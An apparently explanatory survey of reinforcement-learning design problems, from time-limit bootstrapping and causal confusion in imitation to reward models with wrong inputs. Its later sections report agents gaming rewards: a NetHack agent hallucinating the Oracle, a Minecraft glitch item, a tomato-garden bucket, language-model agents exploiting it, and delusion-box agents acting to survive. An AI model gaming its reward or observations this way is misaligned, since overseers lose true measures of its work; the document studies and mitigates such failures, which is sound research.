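Designers often impose a time limit only to make training more varied, since frequent resets let the agent practise from many starting points. The agent is meant to keep running after training, so the cut-off should not affect what it learns. In this case, Pardo and colleagues recommend partial-episode bootstrapping. When an episode runs out of time, the algorithm adds the estimated value of the last state instead of assuming no more reward would have followed.

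If the limit at the fork exists only in training, the agent should always go for the large prize. But if only one visit in ten has six steps left, an agent that treats the cut-off as a real ending will estimate the large prize at 0.5 and take the small one. With partial-episode bootstrapping, a two-step visit ends halfway to the large prize and the algorithm counts the 5 still ahead (ignoring discounting), so the estimate is 5 for any mixture of visits. The agent must still reach the large prize sometimes, or it will have no reliable estimate to use. Pardo and colleagues suggest varying the starting positions enough to ensure this.

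With partial-episode bootstrapping, the agent on the two-goal grid learned to walk to the 50-point goal from everywhere, although it still trained in episodes of three steps. Agents for Hopper and Walker2D trained in episodes of 300 steps and were then run for up to a million. They did much better than agents trained with standard PPO, and the Hopper agent learned to hop for the full million steps, about two hours of simulated time. In another task, the agent controlled a ball that had to push a cube to one target after another, earning 1 point for each. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping reached far more targets than the standard one.

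The same change explained a puzzle about experience replay, the practice of storing past steps and learning from them repeatedly. Zhang and Sutton found in 2017 that learning could get much worse if the store was too large. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this on one of the original problems, a grid with a 200-step limit, but the size of the store made almost no difference when they bootstrapped past the cut-off. Stored cut-offs show where an earlier policy happened to run out of time, so treating them as real endings gives the current policy misleading information.

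In 2018, applying this method to Gym's robots meant removing the library's built-in time limit and modifying the learning algorithm. OpenAI Gym did not clearly distinguish running out of time from other endings, but its successor does (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, *Gymnasium*, 2024). An environment now sends a termination signal when the state itself ends the episode, such as when the robot falls, and a truncation signal when time runs out. A learning algorithm should assume no further reward after termination, but estimate the future reward after truncation. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (*Learning to Locomote*, 2020) call this the "infinite bootstrap" trick and include it among the design choices they examine for walking robots.

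Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference between termination and truncation with a race over a set number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent should drive as fast as it can, even if it would crash just after the line. If the finish is a truncation, the agent will drive as though the race continued, which is slower but safer. Gymnasium's standard time limit signals truncation, so it suits tasks with no real deadline. When there is a deadline, the designer should signal termination and include the remaining time in the observation. Otherwise, as in the fork example, the agent can't base its choices on how much time is left.

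### A clock that made no difference

Kim and Ha trained an agent on Hopper with soft actor-critic instead of PPO, and adding a clock to its observations had no noticeable effect. This is compatible with the gains Pardo and colleagues found, since a clock helps only under certain conditions.

Pardo and colleagues list several reasons why agents without a clock often do well. The agent may rarely reach the limit, its observations may contain clues to the time, it may seldom meet the same state at different times, or discounting may hide the problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is weighted at 37%, and one 500 steps ahead at less than 1%. A limit of 1,000 steps therefore barely affects what the agent should do in the first half of an episode. A final leap also adds proportionally less to the score over 1,000 steps than over the 300 in which Hopper learned to leap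 at the end. The implementation also matters, because if a version of soft actor-critic already estimates value past the cut-off, there are no conflicting updates for a clock to resolve.

Reda and colleagues tried another kind of clock, a phase variable that represents where a robot is in its stride. Hopper learned faster with it but ended with about the same score, and HalfCheetah did not benefit. They explain that the phase only summarises joint angles and speeds that the robot already observes. Those observations do not determine the time remaining in an episode, because two robots with the same joint angles and speeds can have different amounts of time left.

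### Recovering information from history

An agent with memory may be able to infer what its current observation omits. If every episode lasts ten steps, an agent that reaches the fork after four steps has six left, and one that reaches it after eight has two. A recurrent network could learn to count the steps taken. A stack of the last few frames would help only if those frames differed between early and late arrivals. Pardo and colleagues accept that both methods can help, but consider it simpler to supply the time directly, which also makes the learned policy easier to diagnose.

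A fixed window of recent observations is the simplest form of memory, according to the literature review in *Learning What to Memorize* (2021). Its length is hard to choose. McCallum notes in *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning* that too short a window leaves the agent unable to tell some states apart, while each extra step multiplies the number of histories it has to learn about. Most tasks also need more memory at some moments than at others.

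McCallum (1993), in *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory*, proposed adding memory only where it helps to predict reward. The agent begins with a small model of the world and enlarges it by splitting states. McCallum's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning with Selective Perception and Hidden State*, describes the procedure:

1. The agent acts for many steps. For each state in its model, it records the state it came from, the action it took next and the discounted reward that followed.
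2. For each action, it groups these rewards by the previous state and calculates a confidence interval for each group.
3. If the intervals all overlap, it leaves the state alone. If some do not, it replaces the state with several copies, one for each cluster of overlapping intervals.
4. It re-estimates the model's probabilities and repeats the process.

Suppose the agent reaches the fork by a short route with six steps left, or by a long route with two. Going for the large prize earns 5 after the short route and 0 after the long one. With enough visits the intervals separate, and the agent splits the fork into two states. If the large prize instead paid 5 or 0 at random, the average would be 2.5 after either route, and the test would normally leave the fork as one state. This is why McCallum compares rewards across histories instead of splitting any state whose rewards vary a lot.

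He also shows that an agent may need to separate states even when they need the same action. In his example, a robot chooses between two corridors leading to junctions that look the same. It should turn right at both, but one junction leads to much more reward than the other. If the robot treats them as one state, it sees no difference between the destinations and takes the shorter corridor, which leads to the worse junction. His test therefore also separates states with different values. Similarly, the agent on the two-goal grid could have carried out the best policy without a clock but could not learn it without one.

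State splitting needed a great deal of experience, and it had difficulty finding memories that are useful only in combination, because a split on one earlier step might show no benefit alone. McCallum's next method, Nearest Sequence Memory, kept a log of raw experience and chose actions by looking up the past moments whose preceding history best matched the agent's recent history. In two mazes where the agent could sense only the walls next to it, this took about a twentieth of the training that state splitting needed. It also learned two mazes that state splitting had failed to solve. However, it could not distinguish meaningful differences between histories from noise, and it did not always find the best policy.

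McCallum's *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* presents U-Tree, which combines the log with the splitting test. U-Tree can look several splits ahead and can split on a single feature of an earlier observation. McCallum tested it on a simulated motorway where the driver could look in only one direction at a time and had to remember what it had seen elsewhere. There were over 2,500 possible observations, and some situations required a memory of three steps. A fixed window would have needed 2,500³, or about 16 billion, internal states. U-Tree used 143 and drove better than a policy an expert had written by hand in two hours.

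Wierstra and Wiering developed the idea further in *Utile Distinction Hidden Markov Models*, training a model to predict both observations and reward. *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) also built on it and reported better results than U-Tree on tasks that need short-term memory. Most designers now use stacked frames or recurrent networks instead, and the agent learns in training which parts of the history matter. This does not always work, and in imitation learning, added history can make a driving agent worse.

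Memory cannot recover information that never reached the agent. Suppose each episode starts at the fork, and the simulator picks a length of two or six steps without revealing it to the agent. An agent still running after two steps can infer that the episode is long, but if it waits that long in a short episode, it misses the small prize. Even with perfect memory, the agent cannot average more than 2.5, whereas it can average 3 with a clock showing the time left.

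## Adding a brake light to a driving agent's view

Accurate extra information can make an agent worse, as the count sensor did in the spacecraft task. This also happens in imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of from reward. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict the expert's action from each recorded observation. After training, the agent takes the actions the network predicts.

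*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two imagined policies trained to imitate a recorded driver. One receives a camera image of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the recorded driver's actions well, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, so it brakes only when it is already braking. This error is called causal confusion: the policy mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause.

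A hypothetical recording of 1,000 frames shows why training favours the wrong rule. The driver brakes five times, for 20 frames each time, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it makes 10 errors and is 99% accurate. A rule based on pedestrians that is wrong in 30 frames is only 97% accurate. But once the agent is driving, the light depends on the agent's own braking, and because the light starts off, an agent that follows the brake-light rule never brakes.

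Testing on more recordings would not expose the fault, because the expert is driving in those too and the light still predicts the expert's action. The fault appears only when the agent's own actions determine what it observes.

### The previous action as an extra input

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect on five standard tasks: Hopper, a driving task called MountainCar, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained an expert on each task, recorded its behavior, and trained agents to imitate it with and without the expert's previous action in the observation. For MountainCar and Hopper, they added the previous action as an extra number and replaced it with random noise for the comparison agents. For the Atari games, they drew a symbol for the previous action on the screen.

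All the cloned agents predicted the expert's actions in held-out recordings almost perfectly. As the number of demonstrations grew, the agents that couldn't see the previous action approached the expert's score. The agents that could see it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions more accurately than the other agents but played worse.

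Driving agents have shown the same pattern without anyone planting a misleading input. Dequan Wang and colleagues trained agents to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, some with a history of the car's own positions and some without. De Haan and colleagues reproduce their results. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the expert's actions, so lower is better.

| | With history | Without history |
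|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The collision counts vary too much to be convincing alone, but the other measures are consistent with them. Ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation, since it would have made the held-out predictions worse. Two other driving projects also found that history hurt their cloned agents. A car's recent positions reveal its speed, which a driver needs, but they also reveal the driver's recent actions. History can therefore help an agent that learns from reward but harm one that learns by imitation.

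### Searching for the true causes

A designer who knows about the brake light can mask it. When nobody knows which inputs are misleading, correlations in the recordings don't reliably identify them. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input carried about the expert's action. The two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the previous action carried 0.654. A standard statistical test checks whether an input still carries information about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. All three inputs failed this test, because in a deterministic simulator the past already determines the car's position and speed.

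Their remedy is to train a policy for every possible set of causes and then find out which policy works:

1. Treat each subset of the inputs as a candidate. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ candidates, which is 8 for three inputs and about a billion for thirty.
2. Train one network to represent all the candidates. At each training step, choose a subset at random, set the other inputs to zero, tell the network which subset it has, and train it to predict the expert's action.
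3. Score some candidates. One way is to run their policies in the environment and record the total reward of each run. The other is to collect the situations in which the candidates disagree most, ask the expert what to do in them, and compare the answers.
4. Fit a weight to each input according to how the score changes when a candidate includes it. Test the more promising subsets more often, and finish with the highest-scoring subset under these weights.

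In the braking example, one trial run could be enough to reject a policy that uses only the light. The weights in the last step keep the search manageable, since thirty inputs need only thirty weights, but separate weights cannot represent cases where two inputs are useful only together.

Using trial runs, the method identified the correct inputs in MountainCar and Hopper, and within tens of episodes it scored nearly as well as agents that were not given the previous action. It also identified the correct inputs using expert queries, but its final scores were lower. DAgger, an established method in which the expert repeatedly labels situations the agent has reached, needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

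The Atari games were harder because the method needs inputs it can switch off separately, and a single pixel carries little information. De Haan and colleagues first trained another network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. The compression lowered the scores somewhat even without the symbol. Trial runs then removed the symbol's damage in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro, but expert queries were ineffective in all three games. Agreement with the expert seems to be an imperfect guide to the score. The quality of the compression probably matters too. When the researchers replaced MountainCar's three inputs with mixtures of them, the score fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

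In all these tests, the researchers had added the misleading input themselves, and they did not try the remedy on realistic driving. Trial runs also require a trustworthy reward, for the same reason that Kim and Ha's sensor search does.

### Reward models with irrelevant inputs

A reward model can make the same kind of mistake as a cloned driver. In preference-based reward learning, people compare pairs of recorded runs, and the model learns to give the preferred run a higher total reward. If r(A) and r(B) are the totals for two runs, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers B is

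P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Totals of 2 for B and 1 for A would give a probability of 73%. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. A reinforcement-learning agent then maximises the learned reward.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on three simulated robot tasks. The robot moves the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher), feeds a person with a spoon, or scratches an itch on a person's arm. The researchers recorded 324 runs of an expert with varying amounts of random action mixed in, and used the known true reward to label all 52,326 pairs of runs. The table compares agents trained on the learned reward with agents trained on the true one, averaged over three random seeds.

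| Task | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor training of the agents does not explain these failures. In Reacher, the failing agent averaged 45.0 under the learned reward and the successful one averaged 3.4, but the true reward ranked them in the opposite order. Skalse and colleagues use this kind of reversal to define a hackable pair of rewards.

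The true reward in Reacher depends only on the arm's effort and the distance from its tip to the target. The reward model also received the joint angles, joint speeds and target coordinates. In the recordings, high speed went with slightly higher reward, so the model learned to add a small bonus for speed. The agent then folded its arm and spun much faster than in any recorded run, which made the bonus large. Performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, and the more of them they left in, the worse the agent did.

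Removing irrelevant inputs did not help with feeding, where the main error involved a relevant input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. In nearly all the recorded runs, the spoon approached from the front, so moving it further in that direction had almost always been good. The model failed to learn that this stops being true once the spoon reaches the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon past the person's face and behind their head.

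Itch scratching failed even with perfect labels, more data, every relevant input and no irrelevant ones. Scratching depends on a combination of contact, force and movement that the model did not learn. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a yes-or-no input for whether the robot had just scratched successfully. Like the arm-tip position in Weihing and Eivazi's experiments, this input could in principle be calculated from the others.

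Missing inputs reduced success even more. In a separate feeding experiment, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when the reward model could not observe the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the missing input caused the failures by making the reward model inaccurate.

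Because the preferences came from a formula, the experiments do not measure how often human comparisons would lead to these errors. Human judgements would probably add noise, and in the simulations even about 3% wrong labels made the agents much worse while held-out accuracy stayed high. But for HalfCheetah, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward roughly matched the true one with the two larger sets of comparisons.

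Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the agent for behaving unlike the recordings. This made performance worse, because the agent exploited the penalty too. They think collecting new comparisons during training is more promising, because people could then mark the spinning arm as bad once it appears.

### Learning from one's own actions

A reinforcement-learning agent that saw the brake light would sometimes try braking with the light off, and would discover that this prevents crashes. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) makes this argument in general form. Learning is online when the agent collects its own experience by acting. Correlations between actions and rewards can mislead a learner when the two share an unobserved cause, called a hidden confounder. An online agent chooses its actions from its own observations, perhaps with some random exploration,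 so nothing hidden from it can influence those choices. The reward that tends to follow an action in its experience is therefore the reward the action causes.

Schulte and Poupart illustrate this with a hockey player close to the goal. The player and the goalkeeper are each healthy with probability 1/2. The player shoots only when healthy, and a shot scores only if the player is healthy and the goalkeeper is not. A coach who studies match records without knowing who was healthy will find that half of all shots score. If the coach then orders every player near the goal to shoot, only a quarter will score, because half of them will be unhealthy. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks an action imposed from outside,

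P(score | shot) = 1/2, but P(score | do(shot)) = 1/4

The coach could get the right answer without learning anything about the players' health. Ordering shots at random and counting the goals would give 1/4.

The formal model assumes that an action cannot affect the state in which the agent chooses it. The brake light breaks this assumption if the recording is too coarse to separate pressing the brake from the light coming on, because both then fall in the same time step. Schulte and Poupart use the assumption to simplify their proofs and say that their main conclusions hold without it.

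An experiment by de Haan and colleagues supports the argument. They trained an agent on the Hopper task with generative adversarial imitation learning, in which the agent acts in the environment and learns to make its behaviour indistinguishable from the expert's. The agent learned about equally well with and without the previous action in its observations, although it needed roughly 1,500 episodes.

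The argument is only about what an agent's experience can reveal. An agent with limited training may still learn the wrong thing, as when Kim and Ha's Hopper did much worse after they added its horizontal position to its observations. Training may also lack the variety needed to separate two explanations. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the game as a case in which agents can confuse running to the right with getting the coin. The reward is correct and the agent learns from its own actions, but both goals lead to the same behaviour until someone moves the coin.

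Online learning also does not protect against a bad reward. The agents that Tien and colleagues trained correctly learned from their own actions that spinning the arm caused a high reward, but the reward function, which was itself learned, was wrong.

### Logged data from people who saw more

Many agents have to learn from logs of human behavior because trial and error would be slow or dangerous. Learning from logs avoids this problem if the learner can observe everything that influenced the people whose actions were recorded. Schulte and Poupart cite AlphaGo, a Go-playing system that first learned from recorded games between experts. The learner sees the whole board, as both players did.

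The hockey coach has no such advantage. Suppose the coach wants to know the value of having players near the goal shoot half the time, and the team keeps the ball half the time when they don't shoot. The team then shoots in two thirds of its attacks. Using the success rate from the match records, the coach would expect 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of a goal per attack, but the correct figure is 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6.

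*Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift* (Etesami and Geiger, 2020) describes a more dangerous case. Self-driving car researchers use drones to film motorway traffic, but the recordings do not show indicator lights. Suppose a car in the slow lane signals before it pulls out, and the driver behind it in the fast lane sees the signal and slows down. In the recordings, the car in front pulls out only when the car behind slows. A learner that cannot see the indicator could conclude that keeping its speed up will stop other cars from pulling out, and acting on this could lead to a crash.

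Unlike the brake-light agent, which fails because it has an input it should ignore, this one lacks an input it needs. Recording the indicators would solve the problem. For cases where that is impossible, Etesami and Geiger show how to use knowledge of the sensors to work out which effects of an action are consistent with the recordings. When the sensors cannot distinguish all the states, this usually leaves a range of possible effects. The same risk arises if a designer removes a sensor from a robot and trains the new version on the old one's logs, because the old robot's actions depended on readings the new one does not receive.

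Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, address logs with two kinds of missing information. In their main example, airline pricing, the experts know about seasonal demand, but the logs omit it. The logged prices also depend on changing operating costs, which neither the experts nor the learner can see at the time. A learner could use past prices to estimate the season, but those prices also reflect the costs, so ordinary cloning would copy the effect of the costs as if it were the experts' decision.

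Their method assumes that the disturbance from costs is unrelated to disturbances more than k steps in the past. It trains one model to predict the most recent k steps from the older history, then trains the policy on these predictions instead of the actual recent steps. The predictions can still contain information about the season, but not about the current disturbance.

In a simulation of ticket pricing, cloning earned little more than a random policy, and giving the cloned agent the full history made almost no difference. The new method came closest to the experts. It also did best on three simulated robots that had to match a changing target speed that was missing from the logs. Its advantage shrank as k grew, because older history is less informative about the present. With k at 20 in the pricing task, it did about as well as a method that ignores the season.

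Shao and colleagues also assume that the disturbance adds to the expert's action and that the designer knows k or an upper limit for it, although the designer generally cannot confirm the value of k from the logs. They warn that the method does not suit every setting, particularly healthcare, where hidden factors often act in more complicated ways.

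## Rewards computed from what the screen shows

A reward program for a video game can read the game's internal variables or only what the screen displays. The two usually agree, but if an agent finds a way to make them disagree, it can collect a reward based on the display without doing the task.

### The Oracle in NetHack

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game that draws its world in text characters. The player explores a maze of underground levels, different in every game, while fighting monsters and looking for food. Researchers train agents on it through the NetHack Learning Environment. In the Oracle task, one of several included in the environment, the agent receives a reward of 50 for finding a character called the Oracle, who lives more than five levels down, and nothing for getting closer. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without recordings of human play.

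Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, gave the agent a second reward to guide it. NetHack displays a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." They turned these messages into a reward in three steps:

1. They took about 500,000 pairs of screens from earlier games and asked Llama 2, a language model, which screen's message suggested better play.
2. They trained a reward model on its answers, using the standard formula for learning from preferences.
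3. They trained the agent on a weighted sum of this reward and the task's own reward. The reward for a message shrank each time the message reappeared in the same game.

The agent completed the Oracle task in about 30% of attempts, but Klissarov and colleagues found that it almost never went past the first level.

Instead, the agent survived there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations when eaten. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. While a character is hallucinating, the game draws monsters as randomly chosen creatures. The agent then found another monster and avoided attacking it, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent survived long enough, the game eventually drew the monster as the Oracle. The reward program checked only whether a nearby character looked like the Oracle, so it recorded a success.

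The screen contained enough information to reject these successes, because NetHack displays "Hallu" at the bottom while the character is hallucinating. The reward program ignored that part of the screen, so its input was the same for a real Oracle and a hallucinated one. Klissarov and colleagues also tested a corrected version of the task, which counts a success only if the character is not hallucinating, and their agent could still complete it, although less often. The training method could therefore produce the intended behaviour, but the original reward had made hallucinating an easier way to succeed.

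An agent trained on the task reward alone did not discover the trick. Klissarov and colleagues explain that the second reward gave their agent new abilities, which it could then use to exploit the first. They call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards can each lead to acceptable behaviour alone but to bad behaviour when combined. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, report a similar explanation for why earlier agents had missed it. The researchers suspected that the language model's preferences made the search more powerful, so the agent encountered rarer parts of the game. (Dharna and colleagues put the success rate at 40%, but the original paper gives about 30%.)

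The name "misalignment by composition" is slightly misleading because the task reward had the flaw all along. Earlier agents looked well behaved on this task only because they were too weak to exploit the flaw.

Small changes to the second reward affected which solution the agent found. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without changing their meaning, the resulting agent went down the dungeon to look for the Oracle. With the original instructions, agents trained using the largest version of Llama 2 earned the reward much more consistently than those trained using the two smaller versions. A designer who had used a smaller model or different wording might never have noticed the flaw.

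### Phantom tools and animated flowers

Dharna and colleagues describe a similar problem in Minecraft. In 2022, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to imitate videos of human players and then used reinforcement learning to improve it. The agent earned rewards for obtaining certain items, which the reward program detected from the player's inventory. A glitch makes an unusable picture of an item appear there if the player clicks on the item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment. The agent learned to use this glitch to collect the reward for a crafting table, which left it without the real table it needed to make a wooden pickaxe.

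The researchers avoided the problem by starting from a version of the agent that had trained only on the first few minutes of human games. They think this version was already better at making basic tools, so it could earn larger rewards that required real ones. In Minecraft, an agent that settles for a phantom item can miss these later rewards. The NetHack agent had no later rewards to miss, because the Oracle task ends when the reward program detects the Oracle.

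A reward program can also be too sensitive to what is on the screen. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, in which a player may take tens of thousands of actions before winning a badge. To encourage exploration, he added a reward for new screens. The program shrank each screen to a small image and compared it with the images it had already stored. If none was similar enough, the program rewarded the agent and stored the new image.

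According to Whidden's account in Dharna and colleagues, the agent quickly learned to leave the starting room. It then stayed in one part of the first town, where the movements of animated water, flowers and people walking around kept combining into new screens. Suppose the water and the flowers each have 4 animation frames, and two people each wander around their own 15 squares. The agent could then see 4 × 4 × 15 × 15 = 3,600 different screens without moving.

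Whidden solved this by raising the threshold for novelty, so that small animations no longer earned repeated rewards. The agent then began to explore the rest of the map. Setting the threshold too high would also remove the reward for new places that resemble old ones.

Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after an agent rewarded for novelty that gets stuck watching a screen of random static. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the Pokémon agent would have avoided this trap if it had observed only that flowers were present, instead of every pixel. They add that it might then have found an endless source of novelty among the higher-level observations. The Pokémon reward depended on details irrelevant to exploration, whereas the NetHack reward left out a detail that determined whether the agent had succeeded.

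### Agents that change their own observations

Eating the mold changed what the NetHack agent and the reward program observed without bringing the agent any closer to the Oracle. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a much simpler example, in which an agent waters tomatoes in a small garden by walking onto their squares. At each step, every watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out. The reward is the number of tomatoes that appear to be watered. One square contains a bucket, and while the agent stands there with the bucket over its head, every tomato looks watered. A separate score, hidden from the agent, counts the tomatoes that really are watered.

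In a garden with ten tomatoes, an agent in the bucket receives a reward of 10 at every step. If all ten were watered when the agent went in, about half would be dry after 23 steps, since 0.97²³ is roughly 0.5, but the reward would still be 10. An agent that waters the tomatoes will usually receive less, because some dry out while it walks to others.

Leike and colleagues recognise that this may seem unfair to the agent. It has no obvious way to distinguish the bucket, which is a mistake, from a clever invention such as a sprinkler that waters the whole garden. They tested two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms on their gridworlds. Both learned to maximise the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden scores in tasks where the two measures differed. Leike and colleagues expected this because neither algorithm had a mechanism for handling the difference.

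Language models can show the same gap without training on the task. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds to text and tested four models on them. The prompts gave each model the grid, its own symbol and the available actions, but did not explain the goal. The table shows the average results for the tomato garden.

| Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
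|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

Çağatan and Zhao consider the large gaps for the two GPT models consistent with exploiting the bucket. The models were far from exploiting it fully, though, as an agent that went straight to the bucket and stayed there should get close to the maximum visible reward. Some of the models' visits to the bucket may have been accidental, since they had not been told that the task was to water tomatoes. In another gridworld, a boat race, Çağatan and Zhao gave Qwen3-235B-Instruct an explicit goal, and its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. A similar test in the garden would help show how much of the gap came from the missing instructions.

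Ring and Orseau (2011) had explored the idea behind the bucket earlier, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They studied theoretical agents that can change their own inputs however they choose, an ability they called the delusion box. The agents were based on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Ring and Orseau compared agents that seek reward, goals, accurate predictions or knowledge, and concluded that only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves entirely as expected.

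According to LessWrong's *delusion box* page, a reinforcement-learning agent would replace its inputs with whatever signals the maximum reward, regardless of what happened in the outside world, because its utility depends only on those inputs. An agent that seeks accurate predictions could choose inputs that are easy to predict. A knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to do this, because it learns nothing about the world from inputs it has chosen itself.

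Ring and Orseau also considered what happens if the environment can rewrite the agent's code. They found that under reasonable circumstances, the reinforcement-learning agent would behave exactly like one whose only task is to survive, because once the box provides the maximum reward, the agent can lose it only if something interferes with its code. The result applies to an ideal agent that can work out in advance what the box does. An agent that learns by trial and error has to come across such an opportunity first, which required a good deal of skill in NetHack.

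### Learning when the reward may be wrong

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) extended the Markov decision process to cover cases where the reward an agent observes may differ from the true one because of a sensor fault or a software bug. They found that traditional reinforcement-learning methods do badly in this setting, even under strong simplifying assumptions and even when the agent tries to allow for the possible errors.

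A hypothetical example shows why allowing for errors is not enough. Each day, a robot chooses between two rooms. Its sensor gives a reward of 7 in room A and 10 in room B. Either both readings are correct, or a fault in room B raises a true reward of 0 to 10. The robot has no other evidence. If it chooses room B with probability p, its average loss compared with the best choice is

- 3(1 − p) if the sensor works
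- 7p if the sensor is faulty

A robot that maximises the observed reward always chooses room B, so it loses 7 a day if the sensor is faulty. Choosing room B 30% of the time limits the loss to 2.1 a day whether or not the sensor is faulty, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. More experience does not help because the robot gets the same readings in both cases.

One remedy Everitt and colleagues propose is to give the agent richer data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so the only evidence about a faulty state's reward comes from the faulty state itself. In decoupled reinforcement learning, which Leike and colleagues describe, the agent can learn about a state's reward while it is somewhere else. Suppose three other rooms each have a monitor showing the true reward of room B. If all three show 0, the robot has good reason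 to distrust the reading of 10 it gets in room B.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that when systematic sensor errors cause the problem, richer data can sometimes solve it completely. Leike and colleagues note that several existing methods provide such data, including learning from human preferences. A person comparing recordings of the garden could mark the bucket as bad even when the agent is not in it. The extra sources don't help if they all share the same fault, which can happen when several people judge a robot from one camera.

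The other remedy is to make the agent optimise less hard, by having it choose at random among the options that are good enough instead of taking the one with the highest observed reward. Suppose 20 places have an observed reward of at least 8 out of 10, and one of them is a faulty place with an observed reward of 10 and a true reward of 0. An agent that always picks the highest observed reward may end up in the faulty place every time. Choosing at random among the 20 gives an average true reward of at least 19/20 × 8 = 7.6.

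This method requires the reward to be wrong in only a small fraction of states, and Everitt and colleagues claim only a partial solution under some assumptions. It would probably have done little for the NetHack agent, because nearly all its successes came from hallucinating and a random choice among them would usually have picked one that did.

### Goals about the world

Another proposal is to define the agent's goal over states of the world instead of its observations. Hibbard, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, argues that this is the natural way to avoid wireheading, in which an agent stimulates its own reward signal instead of achieving anything. (The word recalls experiments in which rats received electrical stimulation of the brain.) The agent would work as follows:

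1. It uses its past observations and actions to build a model of the environment and estimate the current state.
2. For each plan it considers, it predicts the states that would follow.
3. It scores those predicted states against the goal, such as the number of watered tomatoes, and chooses the best plan.

In the tomato garden, this agent would have no reason to stay in the bucket. While it is there, every state of the garden produces the same observation, so the observation cannot change the agent's belief about the tomatoes. The agent can only predict their state from the 3% chance that each one dries out per step. Starting from ten watered tomatoes, it would expect about five to still be watered after 23 steps, fewer than if it had kept watering them.

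One objection is that the agent can only estimate the state of the world from its sensors, so a misleading sensor can still make that estimate wrong. Hibbard accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but replies that an inaccurate one would cause serious failures much simpler than wireheading. His example is shooting oneself after mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

This reply is strongest when the agent can check its model. An agent that does not know whether the bucket is a sprinkler could wear the bucket for 23 steps and then take it off. If the bucket waters the garden, all the tomatoes should still be wet, but otherwise about half should be dry. An agent whose goal concerns the tomatoes has a reason to make this check, since the answer affects its plans, but one that maximises the number of tomatoes that look watered does not, because taking off the bucket can only lower its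 reward.

If no check is possible, the agent has to rely on its prior assumptions. In the two-room example, a robot whose goal is the true reward should choose room B only if it estimates a more than 70% chance that the sensor is working. It cannot use the readings to check that estimate.

The designer also has to connect the goal to the right part of the agent's model. This can be easy in a hand-written simulator, as when Klissarov and colleagues added a check for hallucination. But a learned model may have no single variable for a watered tomato. The designer would then probably need to train the agent to recognise watered tomatoes from examples, and those examples would be observations too.

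*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a related fix in a simulator. A robot can carry each of four pieces of dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and a cheap sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty. An agent trained on the sensor's count covered two pieces and delivered none to the bin. Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt or for still carrying it when the episode ended. An agent trained with this penalty covered none and delivered two.

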